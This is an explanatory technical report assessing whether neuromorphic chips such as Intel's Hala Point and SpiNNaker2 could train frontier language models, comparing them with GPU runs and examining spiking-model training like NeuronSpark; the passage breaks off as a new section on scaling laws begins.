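# Can neuromorphic hardware train frontier AI models, or only run them?

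## What training requires that inference does not

Neuromorphic hardware is computer hardware that copies some features of the brain. In a brain, the connections between nerve cells both store what the animal has learned and help compute with it, and a cell sends a pulse only when its input is strong enough. Neuromorphic chips may place memory beside the computing circuits, send signals only when events occur, or do both, and some also do arithmetic with currents and voltages instead of binary numbers. The idea dates to the 1980s, when Carver Mead proposed using the physics of analog circuits to imitate neurons.

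The motive for neuromorphic hardware today is mostly to save energy. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which companies train most large AI models, keeps its main memory apart from its arithmetic circuits and moves numbers back and forth between them. A design that shortens the distance can save a lot of energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy for one 64-bit access to off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

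An AI model consists of a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training finds their values, and inference uses those values to answer new input. So far, neuromorphic chips have mostly done inference. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) report in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* that most of these chips still depend on models trained on GPUs or other ordinary computers, and the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same arrangement. Patel and Singh judge that no current neuromorphic chip can even run a language model of frontier size.

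Whether neuromorphic hardware can train frontier models matters for policy because some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold). Regulators who look for large GPU clusters could miss a training run on other hardware. If neuromorphic machines can only run finished models, they matter instead for rules about who may deploy those models and how copies spread.

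### Three families of hardware

Digital spiking chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, SpiNNcloud Systems' SpiNNaker2 and IBM's older TrueNorth, are the family closest to the popular picture of a brain-like computer. Each chip has many small cores that exchange short messages representing spikes, and each core has its own fast memory for the weights it uses. One Loihi 2 chip holds up to a million artificial neurons and 120 million connections.

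The usual neuron in these networks is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps one number, the membrane potential V, which rises with input and leaks away over time. Schegolev, Bastrakova and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, give an equation for it in discrete time steps:

V[t] = λ·V[t−1] + W·X[t] − S[t]·θ

Here λ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the fraction of the old potential that remains, X[t] is the input at step t, W holds the weights, and θ is the threshold. The neuron adds the remaining potential to the weighted input. If the sum exceeds θ, it emits a spike (S[t] = 1) and subtracts θ; otherwise S[t] = 0. For example, with λ = 0.9, θ = 1 and a steady weighted input of 0.3, the potential climbs through 0.3, 0.57 and 0.81 to 1.03, then the neuron fires and the potential drops to 0.03. With a steady weighted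 input of 0.05, the potential levels off at 0.5 and the neuron never fires. Because incoming spikes are zeros and ones, the chip can compute W·X[t] without multiplication, by adding the weights of the inputs that fired and skipping the rest. The energy saving comes from avoiding this work and shrinks as more neurons fire.

Digital inference chips that place memory beside computation do not use spikes. The main example, IBM's NorthPole, uses binary numbers and runs ordinary neural networks, but it spreads its memory among the arithmetic units so that weights travel only a short distance. Patel and Singh credit it with up to five times the energy efficiency of an H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, on image recognition.

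Analog in-memory arrays go furthest in combining memory and computation, because the memory itself does the multiplying. The array is a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing, whose electrical conductance G represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages V. Each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents on a shared wire add up (Kirchhoff's law), so the current at output i is the sum over j of G_ij·V_j. *Towards Efficient and Trustworthy AI Through Hardware-Algorithm-Communication Co-Design* (Rajendran, Simeone and Al-Hashimi, 2023) describes this method of multiplying a matrix by a vector. IBM's research chip HERMES does it with phase-change memory, a material that heat pulses switch between a crystalline and a disordered state. It reaches 63.1 trillion operations per second in its low-precision reading mode and 16.1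 trillion, about a quarter of that speed, in its high-precision mode.

A few chips straddle these lines. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has analog neurons that communicate by spikes.

### One training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained to predict the next one. Most of its computation is in layers that multiply a list of input numbers x by a weight matrix W to get y = Wx. Running the model means computing these layers in order. Once a layer has passed on y, the hardware can discard x, keeping only a cache of intermediate results that the model uses to refer back to earlier text.

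Training starts with the same forward pass, but the machine has to keep each layer's x, or be able to recompute it. These stored values are the activations. At the end it compares the prediction with the actual next token and computes the loss, a number that measures the error. Then comes the backward pass. Backpropagation, the standard method, goes through the layers in reverse and works out how the loss would change with each number along the way. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output y. The layer needs two further products:

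- Wᵀg, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the machine hands back to the layer before;
- gxᵀ, the gradient with respect to the weights themselves, for which it needs the stored x.

The machine averages the weight gradients over a batch of many tokens, because a single token gives a very noisy indication of which way a weight should move. An optimizer then updates the weights before the next batch begins. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v.

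Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because it adds the two backward products to the forward pass. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per weight, or 2N for a model that uses N weights per token. Each backward product takes another 2N, so training takes about 6N per token. Patel and Singh use this rule of thumb to estimate that Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took 8.4×10^23 FLOP. The rule leaves out the part of the attention mechanism whose computation grows with the square of the text length. If the machine saves memory by recomputing all its activations, the extra forward pass raises the total to about 8N. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, N counts only those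 weights.

Training takes three times the arithmetic of inference, but that alone would not be a great obstacle for an otherwise suitable chip. The harder requirements are multiplying by transposed weight matrices, storing activations until the backward pass uses them, and updating the weights after every batch. Spiking networks are also difficult to train because a spike is a sudden step, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold. Backpropagation can't use that derivative, so the programmer has to replace it with a smooth approximation called a surrogate gradient.

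### The reference run

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That estimate was at least a year old, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) quoted it in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, but warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague.

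Epoch AI has published no estimate for the closed models of 2026, which are probably larger. It finds that frontier training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs of late 2026 would use some 3 or 4×10^27 FLOP. Progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, may also have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, though more computation is only one possible cause. The 2025 figure is best read as a lower bound on what frontier training now needs, and hardware that cannot meet it will not meet the current requirement.

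The second part of the yardstick is one trillion stored parameters, a round assumption in line with reports about the largest models, whose makers do not disclose parameter counts. A model that used all trillion parameters for every token would reach 5×10^26 FLOP after about 83 trillion tokens. These two numbers define the reference run. The FLOP figure determines how fast a machine must compute, and the parameter count determines how much it must store.

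The steps above determine how much memory training needs. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam using a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and *SlideDP* (2026) gives the same breakdown.

| What the machine holds | Bytes per parameter | For one trillion parameters | Needed for inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | Yes |
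| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | No |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | No |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 8 TB | No |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB | 2 TB |

Sixteen bytes per parameter is common practice, not a physical minimum. *MegaTrain* (2026) uses 12 by omitting the 32-bit master copy. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compress the optimizer's numbers to reach 7 bytes, or 5 if the machine discards each gradient immediately after using it, and report no loss of model quality. A trillion parameters would then need 5 to 7 TB. All of these figures exclude activations.

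### Five requirements

**Arithmetic throughput.** *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses a training time of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4. Finishing the reference run in 90 days requires a sustained 6.4×10^19 FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because better chips and methods overtake them. A nine-month run would still require 2×10^19 FLOP per second. Running a trillion-parameter model at 50 tokens a second for one user requires 10^14 FLOP per second, less than two millionths of the 90-day figure.

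Peak speeds on data sheets are a poor guide to whether a machine meets this requirement. Epoch's figures for Grok 4 imply that each H100 did about 560 trillion useful operations per second, a seventh of the 3,958 trillion that Katti and colleagues list as its throughput. The listed number is a peak for low-precision arithmetic. Peak speeds listed for neuromorphic chips should be discounted by at least the same factor.

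The energy advantage of neuromorphic chips also shrinks in training. When a model writes text for a single user, it uses each weight once per token, so the machine fetches two bytes for every two operations and spends most of its energy moving data. In training, thousands of tokens pass through each layer together, and each fetched weight is used for all of them. A GPU then spends most of its time on arithmetic, which leaves less wasted data movement for a neuromorphic design to eliminate.

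**Numerical precision.** Inference works with low-precision numbers. Patel and Singh cite a method that compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Training has to add up many tiny changes, which low-precision numbers can lose to rounding. In the 16-bit format BF16, the next value above 1 is 1.0078, so a weight of 1 that should grow by 0.001 rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should double the weight, but in BF16 they leave it unchanged. This is why training uses a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) retains even where the multiplications use 8 or 4 bits. *M+Adam* (2026) changes the form of the update so that an 8-bit master copy is enough, but the method needs an extra running average and ends up saving little memory. A neuromorphic chip could therefore do the multiplications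 at low precision, but it needs somewhere to keep exact running totals.

**Memory for training state.** An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 25 of them could hold the reference model's 16-bit weights, and 200 could hold the full 16 TB of training state. Training also needs memory that can be rewritten often. An inference chip can load its weights once, while a training chip rewrites all of them, along with the optimizer's averages, after each batch. This is routine for ordinary digital memory. Analog devices differ from one another and do not land exactly on their target conductance, which is tolerable when weights are loaded once with care, but much less so when they are repeatedly adjusted by small amounts.

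**Communication between chips.** Developers speed up training by giving different parts of the batch to many copies of the model. The copies must average their gradients before each update. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* states that, with the usual ring method and K copies, each copy sends and receives 2(K−1)/K times the size of the data. The reference model has 2 TB of gradients, so with many copies, each one sends and receives nearly 4 TB per update. During inference, the chips that share one copy must still exchange data, but separate copies don't need to communicate and can run in different buildings. Networks built for sparse spikes are poorly suited to gradient traffic, because nearly every weight has a nonzero gradient over a large batch.

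**Training requires a learning algorithm shown to improve with scale.** A company that spends half a billion dollars on a run wants evidence that the method still works at that size, and backpropagation has that evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's own measurements of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which improve throughout. The data come from one company and are plotted by release date, so they cannot separate the effect of size from that of better data or methods, but no alternative has a comparable record. Schegolev and colleagues describe three ways to train spiking networks: converting a conventionally trained network, adapting backpropagation to spikes, and using local learning rules, which change a connection using only signals available near it. They find that spiking networks trained with adapted backpropagation are still less accurate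 than conventional networks, and that the local methods they review need considerably more computation. A local rule would reduce the demands on memory and communication, but researchers would still have to show that it can train a large model.

### Three meanings of "could train"

Much disagreement about whether neuromorphic hardware can train models comes from different meanings of "can train". One meaning is that somebody has already done it, and the evidence for that is a trained model, its size and its accuracy. For this claim, it matters which machine calculated the weight changes. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes off-chip learning, in which ordinary computers with GPUs train a spiking network and engineers copy the weights to the neuromorphic device, from on-chip learning, in which the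 device adjusts its own connections.

Saying that hardware can train a frontier model can also mean that training is physically possible. This is a weak claim for digital chips, because any hardware that multiplies, adds and stores numbers can carry out backpropagation given enough chips and time. If training would take ten million chips or a century, it is possible but impractical. The claim is stronger for analog arrays, because noise and imprecision in writing the weights might stop training from converging no matter how many arrays are used.

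It can also mean that training would be cheaper than on GPUs. A developer who can buy GPUs freely would ask for this, though one who cannot might not need it to be cheaper. For the reference run, neuromorphic hardware would have to beat $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours. Low power draw alone is not enough, because a machine that draws a tenth of the power and takes ten times as long uses the same amount of electricity.

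## The largest neuromorphic machines measured against a frontier training run

At its reported peak speed, Intel's Hala Point would need about 790 years to complete the reference run. About 3,200 such machines could finish in 90 days, apparently using a small fraction of the electricity that GPUs use. But the reported peak appears to count many operations that the machine skips, and the energy advantage disappears when those operations are excluded.

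### The machines and their uses

Hala Point holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a chassis the size of a microwave oven. Intel delivered it in early 2024 to Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Intel (2024) calls it a research prototype, and The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) reports that Intel will not sell it commercially.

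Darwin Monkey, a machine at Zhejiang University in China, has more neurons. The university says the machine has 15 servers, each with 64 of the university's Darwin-III chips, and that each chip has more than 100 million synapses (connections between neurons).

The largest SpiNNaker2 machine is in Dresden. It had 35,000 chips and more than five million processor cores when it began operating in April 2025, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). SpiNNcloud, the company that sells the technology, has since renamed itself Sparxity. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has installed 656,640 cores at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre. At 152 cores per chip, that is 4,320 chips.

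Some advertised totals for SpiNNaker2 seem to describe a larger machine than anyone has installed. heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* gives a peak of 0.3 quintillion operations per second for 656,640 cores, which would mean 69 trillion per chip. That peak fits the full design better. German Pavilion's *SpiNNaker2* (2023) puts the full design at 69,120 chips, which works out at 4.3 trillion operations per second per chip. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) similarly quotes 10.5 billion neurons for a machine of about 650,000 cores. That total also matches the full design, because Neural Loop's hardware guide *SpiNNaker 2* gives 152,000 neurons and 152 million synapses per chip. The SpiNNaker2 rows below use these per-chip figures.

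| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Peak operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2,600 W maximum | 20 quadrillion |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | over 2 billion | over 96 billion | 2,000 W typical | no figure given |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 35,000 | about 5.3 billion | about 5.3 trillion | no confirmed figure | about 150 quadrillion |
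| SpiNNaker2, Jülich | 4,320 | about 0.66 billion | about 0.66 trillion | no confirmed figure | about 19 quadrillion |

Researchers have used these machines mainly to run simulations and already trained models, and the best-documented work on Loihi 2 used far fewer chips than Hala Point has. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes a simulation of a fruit fly's entire brain, wired with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 Loihi 2 chips. The simulation ran over 100 times faster than on conventional hardware. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) used 32 chips for a standard engineering calculation, and *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) ran a language model on 24 chips.

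Sandia has used its own SpiNNaker2 system to simulate how heat flows through materials. Leipzig University mainly uses its system to search for new drugs, according to *Inspired by the brain* (Grimm, 2025). Zhejiang University has simulated animal brains on Darwin Monkey and run a "brain-inspired" DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, several times the machine's synapse count, so the model it ran was presumably a much smaller version.

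TU Dresden bought Capella, a cluster of 496 H100 GPUs, and expects it to help train European language models. The university lists Capella at €12 million and SpiNNaker2 at €9 million (TU Dresden, 2024). Capella's peak is 0.98 quintillion 16-bit operations per second. By the estimate in the table, it can perform about five times as many operations per euro as SpiNNaker2.

### What the 20 petaops include

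Intel reports that Hala Point can reach 20 petaops, or 2×10^16 operations per second. The time for the reference run is then:

5×10^26 ÷ (2×10^16 per second) = 2.5×10^10 seconds ≈ 790 years

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time would take about 3,200 machines with a total of 3.7 million Loihi 2 chips. At 2,600 watts per machine, they would draw 8.4 megawatts and use 18 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 310 gigawatt-hours, about 17 times as much.

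This calculation favors Hala Point because it counts each 8-bit integer operation as one FLOP and assumes that every machine runs at its peak for all 90 days. At a seventh of peak, the rate that Grok 4's H100s averaged, the job would take 22,500 Hala Points and 126 gigawatt-hours, still less than half the energy the GPUs used.

Intel measured the peak on a simple network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each, fed with random noise. Its engineers had removed nine out of ten connections. Each neuron sent a message only when its value had changed enough, and about 10 percent of the neurons were active at a time. The machine therefore computed only about one in a hundred of the multiplications in the full network. The test covered only the forward pass, and because the input was noise, there was no task on which to measure accuracy.

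Intel's other figures suggest that the 20 petaops include the skipped products. The company says Hala Point can process over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. Counting one multiplication and one addition for each gives 0.76 petaops, 26 times less than the advertised peak. The missing connections and the inactive neurons each account for a factor of ten, so neither could explain that gap alone. Intel probably counts both in the peak, though it doesn't spell out its method.

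Skipping work is a real saving if the network performs just as well without it. For the reference run, a developer would need a model that learns as well as today's while leaving out most of its products, in the backward pass as well as the forward pass. Nobody has shown this for a frontier model. If the machine has to compute every product, its energy advantage is gone:

| Assumption | Machines for a 90-day run | Power | Electricity |
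|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point at 20 petaops | 3,200 | 8.4 MW | 18 GWh |
| Hala Point at a seventh of 20 petaops | 22,500 | 59 MW | 126 GWh |
| Hala Point at 0.76 petaops, nothing skipped | 85,000 | 220 MW | 475 GWh |
| H100s, from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 114,000 GPUs | 144 MW | 310 GWh |

The third row still assumes that Hala Point always runs at its maximum speed, whereas the H100 row is based on an estimate of a real run.

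Even at peak figures, Hala Point performs only 1.4 to 2.7 times as many operations per second per watt as GPUs of the H100's generation, which Nvidia has since replaced with more efficient ones. Hala Point's 20 petaops at 2,600 watts is 7.7 trillion operations per second per watt. Intel claims up to 15 trillion, which implies that the machine drew only about 1,300 watts in the test. TOP500 (2025), a ranking of supercomputers, lists a GPU system that draws 219 kilowatts. Its core count implies 304 modules, each with a processor and a GPU of the H100's generation, so each module draws about 720 watts. At the H100's listed peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second, that is 5.5 trillion per watt.

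### Memory and links

Hala Point has 128 billion synapses. If each one stores an 8-bit weight, eight machines can hold the reference model's trillion weights. Darwin Monkey has fewer synapses, so about ten of those machines would be needed. The full training state of 16 TB would fill about 125 Hala Points at one byte per synapse, and the compressed state of 5 to 7 TB would fill 40 to 55. A fleet of 3,200 Hala Points would have room for about 25 copies of the full state, not counting activations. Engineers would still have to adapt memory designed for synapses to hold the optimizer's running averages.

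The Dresden machine could hold the training state by itself. TU Dresden lists 43 TB of memory, and the 35,000 chips it reported a year later would have 70 TB at the 2 GB per chip described in *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024). But nearly all of this is ordinary memory outside the chips. *Sandia turns on brain-like storage-free supercomputer* (Blocks and Files, 2025) lists 20 MB of fast memory per chip, or 700 GB for the whole machine, which is too little for a trillion 8-bit weights. Most of the training state would have to travel to and from external memory, which neuromorphic designs are meant to avoid.

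The links between Hala Point's chips are slow by GPU standards. They carry a combined 5 TB per second, or about 4.3 GB per second for each chip. Nvidia specifies 900 GB per second for an H100's links to other GPUs in the same server, so a single server with eight H100s has more link capacity than all of Hala Point. But each Loihi 2 chip also does far less arithmetic than an H100, and the ratio of link speed to peak arithmetic speed is about the same for both.

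Communication between machines is the harder problem. If 25 copies of the model trained together, each copy would occupy about 125 Hala Points and would send and receive nearly 4 TB of gradients at every update. Intel's figure of 5 TB per second covers only traffic between chips inside one chassis, so the fleet would also need a fast network connecting the machines. SpiNNaker2 has routers that connect many boards, but their packets carry at most 128 bits, enough for eight 16-bit gradients, so sending 4 TB would take 250 billion packets. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a 1-gigabit Ethernet connection from the chip to its host computer. At that speed, one link would need almost nine hours to carry 4 TB.

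### What more machines would not provide

Adding more machines would provide enough arithmetic throughput and memory capacity, though not necessarily with less electricity than GPUs. The machines would also need a better network to communicate, and the demands on it would grow with their number. Adding machines would not improve numerical precision or provide a proven learning algorithm, which is still lacking.

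Hala Point's 8-bit weights would lose small updates to rounding even more readily than BF16 weights do. Its more than 2,300 conventional x86 processors could keep more exact running totals if they had enough memory, but the updated weights would then have to travel back to the neuromorphic cores. SpiNNaker2 is better equipped for precise updates because its ARM cores can do 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, but its fast matrix units work only with 8-bit and 16-bit integers.

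Intel does not claim that Hala Point could pretrain a frontier model. It suggests that future neuromorphic language models could keep learning from new data, which would save gigawatt-hours of energy by removing the need for periodic retraining. Such models might reduce the number of large training runs but would still need initial training, and Intel says the idea is still in research. Zhejiang University similarly says that online learning without labelled data "could transform AI adaptability", and calls Darwin Monkey a stepping stone towards artificial general intelligence. The university's evidence so far consists of running a model and simulating brains on the machine.

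Jens Meiler, who directs Leipzig University's Institute for Drug Discovery, says of the university's SpiNNaker2 machine, "We can train LLMs on this system" (Leipziger Zeitung, *SpiNNaker2 introducing the new supercomputer at Leipzig University*, 2025). This is plausible for small models. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOP, which the machine could complete in less than two hours at its estimated peak. At that rate, the reference run would take about 850 years.

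Christian Mayr, who led SpiNNaker2's development and founded SpiNNcloud, is more cautious about training. He told the same newspaper that no algorithm can train detailed brain models as effectively as current AI models are trained, which is why his team copied only general principles such as keeping memory close to computation. He also said that SpiNNaker2 is about 18 times more energy-efficient than an Nvidia board on standard language models. The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* reports that SpiNNcloud uses the same number to advertise infrastructure for inference, so the number is not evidence about training.

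The best argument for large neuromorphic machines is that GPUs had a head start. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the success of conventional neural networks drew investment into GPUs, which then improved those networks further. They also cite figures showing that peak arithmetic speed has grown about 60,000-fold every 20 years since the 1990s, while the speed of links between chips has grown only 30-fold. If that continues, methods that communicate less should become more attractive. This is a good reason to fund research on other hardware, but a developer choosing a machine for a training run today still needs a method that works. Gonzalez and colleagues report only tiny training demonstrations (one network had 410 neurons and recognized handwritten digits) and describe larger applications as planned.

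Hector Gonzalez, the paper's lead author and SpiNNcloud's chief executive, told The Next Platform that mixture-of-experts models suit his hardware because they use only part of the network for each input, while GPUs work best when fully occupied. But developers already train such models on GPUs, and the usual FLOP count excludes the unused weights. To gain a further training advantage, SpiNNaker2 would have to skip computation that these models still perform, without reducing how much they learn.

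## Training a spiking language model on GPUs: NeuronSpark

Researchers have trained spiking language models with more than a billion parameters from scratch, using a modified form of backpropagation. This answers the objection that nobody can train such models by the standard method, but it does not show that spiking chips can do the training. Tang (2026) trained NeuronSpark on eight H100 GPUs and used other hardware only to run a finished version.

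### The surrogate gradient

To find how a weight affects the loss, backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the functions between them. In a spiking neuron, one of these functions compares the neuron's potential U with a threshold θ and outputs S, which is 1 for a spike and 0 for no spike. If θ is 1 and a small change in a weight moves U from 0.70 to 0.71, S stays at 0. The slope of S with respect to U is therefore zero, so the whole product is zero and the weight appears to have no effect on the loss.

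Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, describe the usual remedy. A smooth curve that resembles the step is σ(k(U − θ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped sigmoid function and k sets its steepness. Differentiating the curve gives

dS/dU ≈ k · σ(k(U − θ)) · [1 − σ(k(U − θ))]

The program replaces the true derivative with this slope only in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the neuron still either fires or stays silent. NeuronSpark uses k = 4, which makes the slope 1 at the threshold, 0.42 half a unit from it and 0.07 a full unit from it.

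Take a neuron with one input, a weight w of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a potential that keeps 90 percent of its value from one step to the next. The input is 1 at both of two steps. At step 1, U is 0.5 and the neuron stays silent. At step 2, U is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95, and it again stays silent. Suppose that it should have fired at step 2, and that the loss is ½(S − 1)². The backward pass multiplies three numbers:

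- The slope of the loss with respect to S is S − 1 = −1.
- The surrogate slope at U = 0.95 is 0.99. The true slope is 0, and would have ended the calculation here.
- The slope of U at step 2 with respect to w is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, because the weight acted once at step 2 and once at step 1, and 90 percent of the earlier effect remains.

The gradient is −1.88. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.688. If the same input comes again, U reaches 1.31 at step 2 and the neuron fires. (The example ignores the effect of the weight on the reset. Neftci and colleagues report that one learning rule works better with this simplification.)

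A surrogate gradient differs from the true gradient of the loss, so an update can move a weight the wrong way. The method still works in practice, and Neftci and colleagues found that researchers had succeeded with many different surrogate curves. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) tested whether networks trained this way can learn from the timing of spikes as well as their number. They removed all spike-count information from a set of spoken digits. Random guessing would get 5 percent right, but a small network got 23 percent and one with adjustable delays got 48 percent.

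The choice of curve also affects how often the trained network fires, and therefore how fast it runs on hardware that skips inactive neurons. In *Surrogates, Spikes, and Sparsity*, Aliyev, Lopez and Adegbija (2026) used a different surrogate to cut running time on a gesture-recognition task by up to 12 percent, with little loss of accuracy.

### Backpropagation through time

In the example, the backward pass needed the input from step 1 after step 2 had finished. Backpropagation through time extends this to longer sequences. It treats each time step as a layer of a very deep network, with the same weights in every layer, and runs ordinary backpropagation from the last step to the first.

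The memory for this grows with the number of steps, because the machine has to store on the order of N × T values for a layer of N neurons over T steps. A layer of 1,000 neurons running for 2,000 steps needs about two million values, but only its 1,000 current potentials if it runs without learning. Neftci and colleagues cite gesture-recognition spiking networks whose size was limited by GPU memory. Updating the derivatives as the network runs avoids storing the history, but without further approximations it takes on the order of N³ values, or a billion for the same layer.

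An ordinary language model also stores activations for every token during training, so a spiking model that uses one time step per token is not at a disadvantage. A spiking model that uses several steps per token must store correspondingly more. Tang saved memory by recomputing some of these values during the backward pass.

The method needs transposed weights as well as stored states. On a chip with strictly local memory, a neuron can access only its own potential and the weights of its incoming connections. To receive an error from the neurons it feeds, it would also need the weights of its outgoing connections, which are stored with those neurons. The method also relies on automatic differentiation, software that records every operation in the forward pass and derives the backward pass from the record. A programmer using a toolkit such as PyTorch can train a spiking network by overriding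 a single derivative.

GPUs and their software supply all of this, but most spiking chips do not. Neftci and colleagues warn that limits on memory and communication in neuromorphic hardware can impede backpropagation through time. Other methods avoid the surrogate by computing exact gradients from spike times, but they still have to send errors backward.

### From SpikeGPT to NeuronSpark

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained SpikeGPT, the first spiking network to generate language, in versions with 46 million and 216 million parameters. The larger version had three times as many parameters as any earlier spiking network. Most language models are Transformers, which use self-attention to compare each token with the others in the text. Self-attention suits spiking networks poorly because their neurons take in input one step at a time. SpikeGPT instead treats each token as one time step and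 uses RWKV, a design that reads tokens in order and carries a running summary forward.

They estimated that SpikeGPT would need 32 times fewer operations than a comparable ordinary model on hardware that skips silent neurons. But *SpikeDecoder* (2026) points out that SpikeGPT is not fully spiking and still uses ordinary multiplication in places.

NeuronSpark, which Tang published in March 2026 and revised in October, is about five times larger than SpikeGPT. Of its 24 layers, 18 consist mainly of spiking neurons and 6 serve as a memory for earlier text. Tang argues that ordinary spiking neurons suit language badly because they react to every token with the same sensitivity, so they tend to fire almost constantly or hardly at all. In NeuronSpark, the current token sets each neuron's leak, input strength and threshold. The model runs 12 internal steps, called frames, for each token and takes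 a weighted average of the results.

These mechanisms seem fragile. In a short trial with fixed neuron settings, the loss fell to 7.06 and then rose again, and none of the other variants Tang tried trained stably either. Tang did not try every way of retuning them.

NeuronSpark is also only partly a spiking model. Its neurons produce spikes internally but pass on a continuous value computed from the membrane potential. The next layer therefore has to multiply these values by its weights, and a chip could not replace the multiplications with the simple additions that make binary spikes efficient to process.

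The training run lasted about 14 days and ended when the GPU rental ran out. By then the model had processed 2.1 billion tokens and its smoothed loss was near 3.5, down from 11.2. A loss of 3.5 means the model assigned the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3 percent.

The trained model has 1.16 billion parameters. Tang's figure of 1.26 billion belongs to a separate version for hardware tests. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.5×10^19 FLOP for the training run (1.6×10^19 with the larger count), which is about 34 million times less than the reference run. This estimate is probably too low, because the rule assumes that each weight is used once per token, and NeuronSpark uses many of its weights in all 12 frames. The upper limit is 12 times higher, at 1.8×10^20 FLOP, still almost three million times less than the reference run.

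Tang's numbers are not fully consistent. A batch of 512 texts with 2,048 tokens each contains about a million tokens, so training on 2.1 billion tokens should take about 2,000 updates, but the training log runs to 479,000 steps. The log may count units smaller than full batches. Even if each step processed a million tokens, the run would have used at most 1/10,000 of the reference run's computation.

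GPUs trained NeuronSpark inefficiently. On the higher estimate, each H100 averaged 18 trillion useful operations per second, about a thirtieth of the rate that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. One likely reason is that the 12 frames have to run one after another, because a spike in one frame changes the potential in the next. This inefficiency is an argument for building spiking hardware that can train models.

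Tang reports that NeuronSpark averaged 40.0 on eight standard tests, compared with 33.2 for Pythia-1B, an openly published Transformer, after training on the same number of tokens. The fully trained Pythia-1B, which saw 300 billion tokens, scored 42.0, so Tang says NeuronSpark retains 95 percent of its score. That percentage overstates how close the two models are, because the tests offer two or four answers per question and random guessing would score about 34. NeuronSpark's gain over guessing was about three quarters of Pythia's. That would still be impressive for less than a hundredth of the text, but the two models learned from different data, and Tang trained NeuronSpark only once.

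In a hardware test separate from the training, Tang ran the 1.26-billion-parameter version on an FPGA board, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. With a two-token prompt, the board took 24 seconds to produce the first new token and about 12 seconds for each one after that. A Transformer of the same size was about three times slower, but it ran only on the board's small Arm processor, while NeuronSpark also used the programmable circuits. Tang claims that NeuronSpark uses 90 percent less energy than a Transformer, but that figure comes from counting operations in a simulation, not from measuring power.

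### Quality at equal compute

A fairer comparison needs models trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. Saunders, Ren and He (2026) made one in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*. At each of four computation budgets, they trained SpikeGPT-type models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable at that budget. They did the same for Transformers and for RWKV models without spikes.

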